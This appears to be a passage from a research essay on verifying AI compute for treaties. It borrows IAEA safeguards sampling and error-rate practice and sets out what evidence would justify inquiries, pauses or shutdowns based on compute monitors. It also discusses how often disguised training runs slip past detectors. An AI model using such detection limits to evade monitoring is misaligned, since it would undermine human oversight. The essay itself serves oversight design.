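Littlewood and Strigini also mention the option of setting a lower requirement early in a system's working life and openly treating that as a political decision about acceptable risk. This seems the most practical approach for compute monitors. A new monitor could start with the power to trigger inquiries and gain more authority as its record grows.

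### The standard that nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from declared peaceful uses to weapons. Its published safeguards glossary lists the error rates it plans for. Inspectors commonly choose a detection probability of 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high). Before running statistical tests, they usually set the false-alarm probability to a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of false leads they must investigate.

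The target is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, for example. Inspectors then calculate how many items to measure:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state could falsify to hide a significant quantity. In a store of 200 containers, each declared to hold 2 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty four to obtain a significant quantity, so D is 4. Inspectors would need to measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

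The formula assumes that a measurement always reveals a falsified item. According to the glossary, inspectors can achieve a lower detection probability than planned, because it also depends on how well the instruments work. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers from the agency and several American institutions, uses typical inspection data to simulate the probabilities that inspections actually achieve.

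The agency seeks an explanation for a suspicious result before making an accusation. It first treats an inconsistency, such as one between an operator's records and an inspector's observations, as a "discrepancy", which the operator may be able to explain. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, such as a large unexplained difference in the inventory. The agency reports discrepancies to the state, usually within 60 days of an inspection, and notes whether they have been resolved. If the state's explanations remain inadequate, the two sides consult, and the agency may carry out a special inspection with access to additional places or information.

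The list of possible anomalies also includes refusing inspectors access, tampering with equipment and any failure to meet an inspection objective, "regardless of the reason". A state therefore can't avoid questions by leaving inspectors without evidence.

Cochran (2005) criticizes the system in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He notes that the agency's advisers proposed the original numerical goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. He reports that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, measurement errors can hide a diversion. He estimates that the unexplained difference in plutonium accounts could reach a significant quantity in a year at a small plant and in about a month at a large one.

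Cochran's strongest objection is that detection would come too late. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but its goal was to detect the loss of such material within a month. Even detection within 7 to 10 days would leave too little time for diplomacy. The careful steps that protect a compliant state from a false accusation also give a guilty state more time.

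### What carries over to AI compute

The sampling formula applies to chips almost unchanged. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and a forbidden run needs at least 100 of them. A verifier who checks 228 chips at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one involved in the run. If the run needs 1,000 chips, checking 23 is enough. A treaty verifier might therefore need far fewer probes than chips, as long as the operator can't tell which chips are being checked or move the work away from them.

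Imperfect detectors reduce these figures. Suppose the detector catches 43% of the participating chips it checks, the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured for their hardest disguise. If each miss is independent of the others, checking 228 chips gives a 63% chance of finding the 100-chip run. If the detector instead misses either all of the participating chips or none of them, the chance is 39%.

Measurement error grows with the size of the site, as it does at Cochran's plants. At full theoretical speed, the New Carlisle site could carry out about 2.2 × 10^28 operations in a year. If a register of its use were accurate to 1%, a run of 2.2 × 10^26 operations could go unnoticed, which is more than twice the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. Even a small percentage error can therefore be too large at the largest sites, which matter most.

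The graded response carries over well to AI compute, and Kimpson already compares his monitor's alarms to nuclear anomalies. A treaty could also copy the rule about failed objectives, so that a failed sensor or a refused positive control would trigger an inquiry without proof that training had taken place.

Other parts are harder to apply to compute. A stocktake a year later can still reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but chips that carried out a forbidden run are still in their racks and look the same, so the verifier depends on recordings made at the time. The IAEA also estimates the accuracy of its instruments from differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements, collected over many inspections. Compute verifiers have no such history. The parties would also have to agree on an equivalent of the significant quantity and keep revising it.

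### From opening an inquiry to automatic shutdown

Justifying a shutdown takes far more testing than justifying an inspection. With the invented costs in the earlier example, an inspection was worthwhile if an alarm had more than a 1% chance of being true, and a shutdown if it had more than a 33% chance. If one cluster in 1,000 is in violation and the monitor catches 90% of violators, the monitor's false-positive rate must be below about 9% per cluster to justify an inspection. The verifier can show this by testing 32 compliant clusters without a false alarm. To justify a shutdown, the rate must be below 0.18%, which takes about 1,660 compliant clusters without a false alarm. If violations are ten times rarer, the verifier must test about ten times as many clusters in both cases.

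No published standard seems to match kinds of evidence to actions for AI compute, but the limits of each kind of evidence suggest an order.

Laboratory tests come first because the researcher knows the right answer in every trial. They show whether a method can work. Later tests on hardware and workloads not used to build the monitor show whether it might work elsewhere.

Shadow operation means running the monitor at a real site while nobody acts on its alarms. It gives the first realistic false-alarm rate, and the verifier can plant violations to measure how often the monitor misses them. But operators have less reason to evade a monitor whose alarms have no consequences, so shadow operation shows less about how well the monitor detects evasion.

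Full shutdown drills test the switch, the people and the restart together. They provide little evidence about whether the monitor picks the right targets, so a verifier needs both drills and shadow operation.

Independent assessment is a check on all the other evidence, because companies and developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. An outsider with enough access can find what they left out, as METR did when it found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring.

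| Action after an alarm | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|
| Ask the operator for an explanation | Laboratory tests on new recordings, and few enough false alarms for staff to follow up |
| Send inspectors | Tests on unfamiliar hardware and workloads, a period of shadow operation at that site, and regular positive controls |
| Throttle or pause while someone checks | Longer shadow operation without changes to the monitor, and drills of both the pause and the restart |
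| Shut down after a human decision | All of the above, an independent assessment, and evidence about the particular case from a source with different errors |
| Shut down automatically | All of the general evidence above, a proven limit on false trips across the whole site, repeated drills from planted violation to stopped machines, and a long search for disguises by outsiders |

Evidence about the particular case matters for the fourth action because an average error rate can't show whether a particular accusation is true. Automatic shutdown leaves no time to gather such evidence, so the monitor's general record has to be much stronger.

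The order can change when delay is dangerous or when the party taking the action also bears the harm it causes. OpenAI pauses its own agents on weaker evidence than the standard in the table, which is reasonable because a false trip mostly harms OpenAI. If a treaty verifier paused a foreign company's servers on the same evidence, a false trip would harm that company rather than the verifier.

### Where the published monitors stand

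| Monitor | Best evidence so far | What is missing | Action it could support now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | Nine GPU models, each tested as unfamiliar hardware; false-positive rate of 3.06% per window | Shadow operation, clusters of more than eight GPUs, proof that counters are genuine | A cloud provider's choice of which jobs to look into |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 930 recordings on one card, tested on unfamiliar model families | An overall false-positive rate, other cards, continuous operation | None outside the laboratory |
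| Kimpson, declared work | 188 of 188 episodes in seven runs; up to 6.3 false alarms an hour during text generation | Other cards, larger models, new recordings of prompt processing, disguises adapted to the monitor | Questions to the operator, in a supervised trial |
| Kimpson and colleagues, facility meter | 2,000 simulated compliant days; 87% of 200 runs under the hardest disguise caught within a day | Any measurement from a real facility | None yet; the results justify installing a meter for shadow operation |

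None of the four has evidence from shadow operation or shutdown drills, so none can justify a pause, let alone a shutdown, without other evidence.

The last column is a judgement, and a cautious reader might put Rahman and Tajdari's detector lower. It wrongly flags 3.06% of 30-second windows, or about 88 a day on a machine doing only compliant work, so a provider would have to combine many windows before looking into a job. The provider could then check its own billing and job records without disturbing the customer, so a fairly weak alarm may be good enough.

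Kimpson's results need similar care because he measured detection for most kinds of hidden training on development-stage recordings, before scoring the test day. Only the false-positive rates and the continuous monitor's results come from recordings he had set aside.

The next step for the chip-counter detector would be fairly cheap because it reads counters that the chips already have. A cloud provider that ran it in shadow operation on 1,000 servers for a month would collect about 83 machine-years of data. If there were no false alarms and the servers behaved independently, the provider could claim a false-alarm rate below one per 28 machine-years. That rate would still allow about one false alarm a day across a fleet of 10,000 machines.
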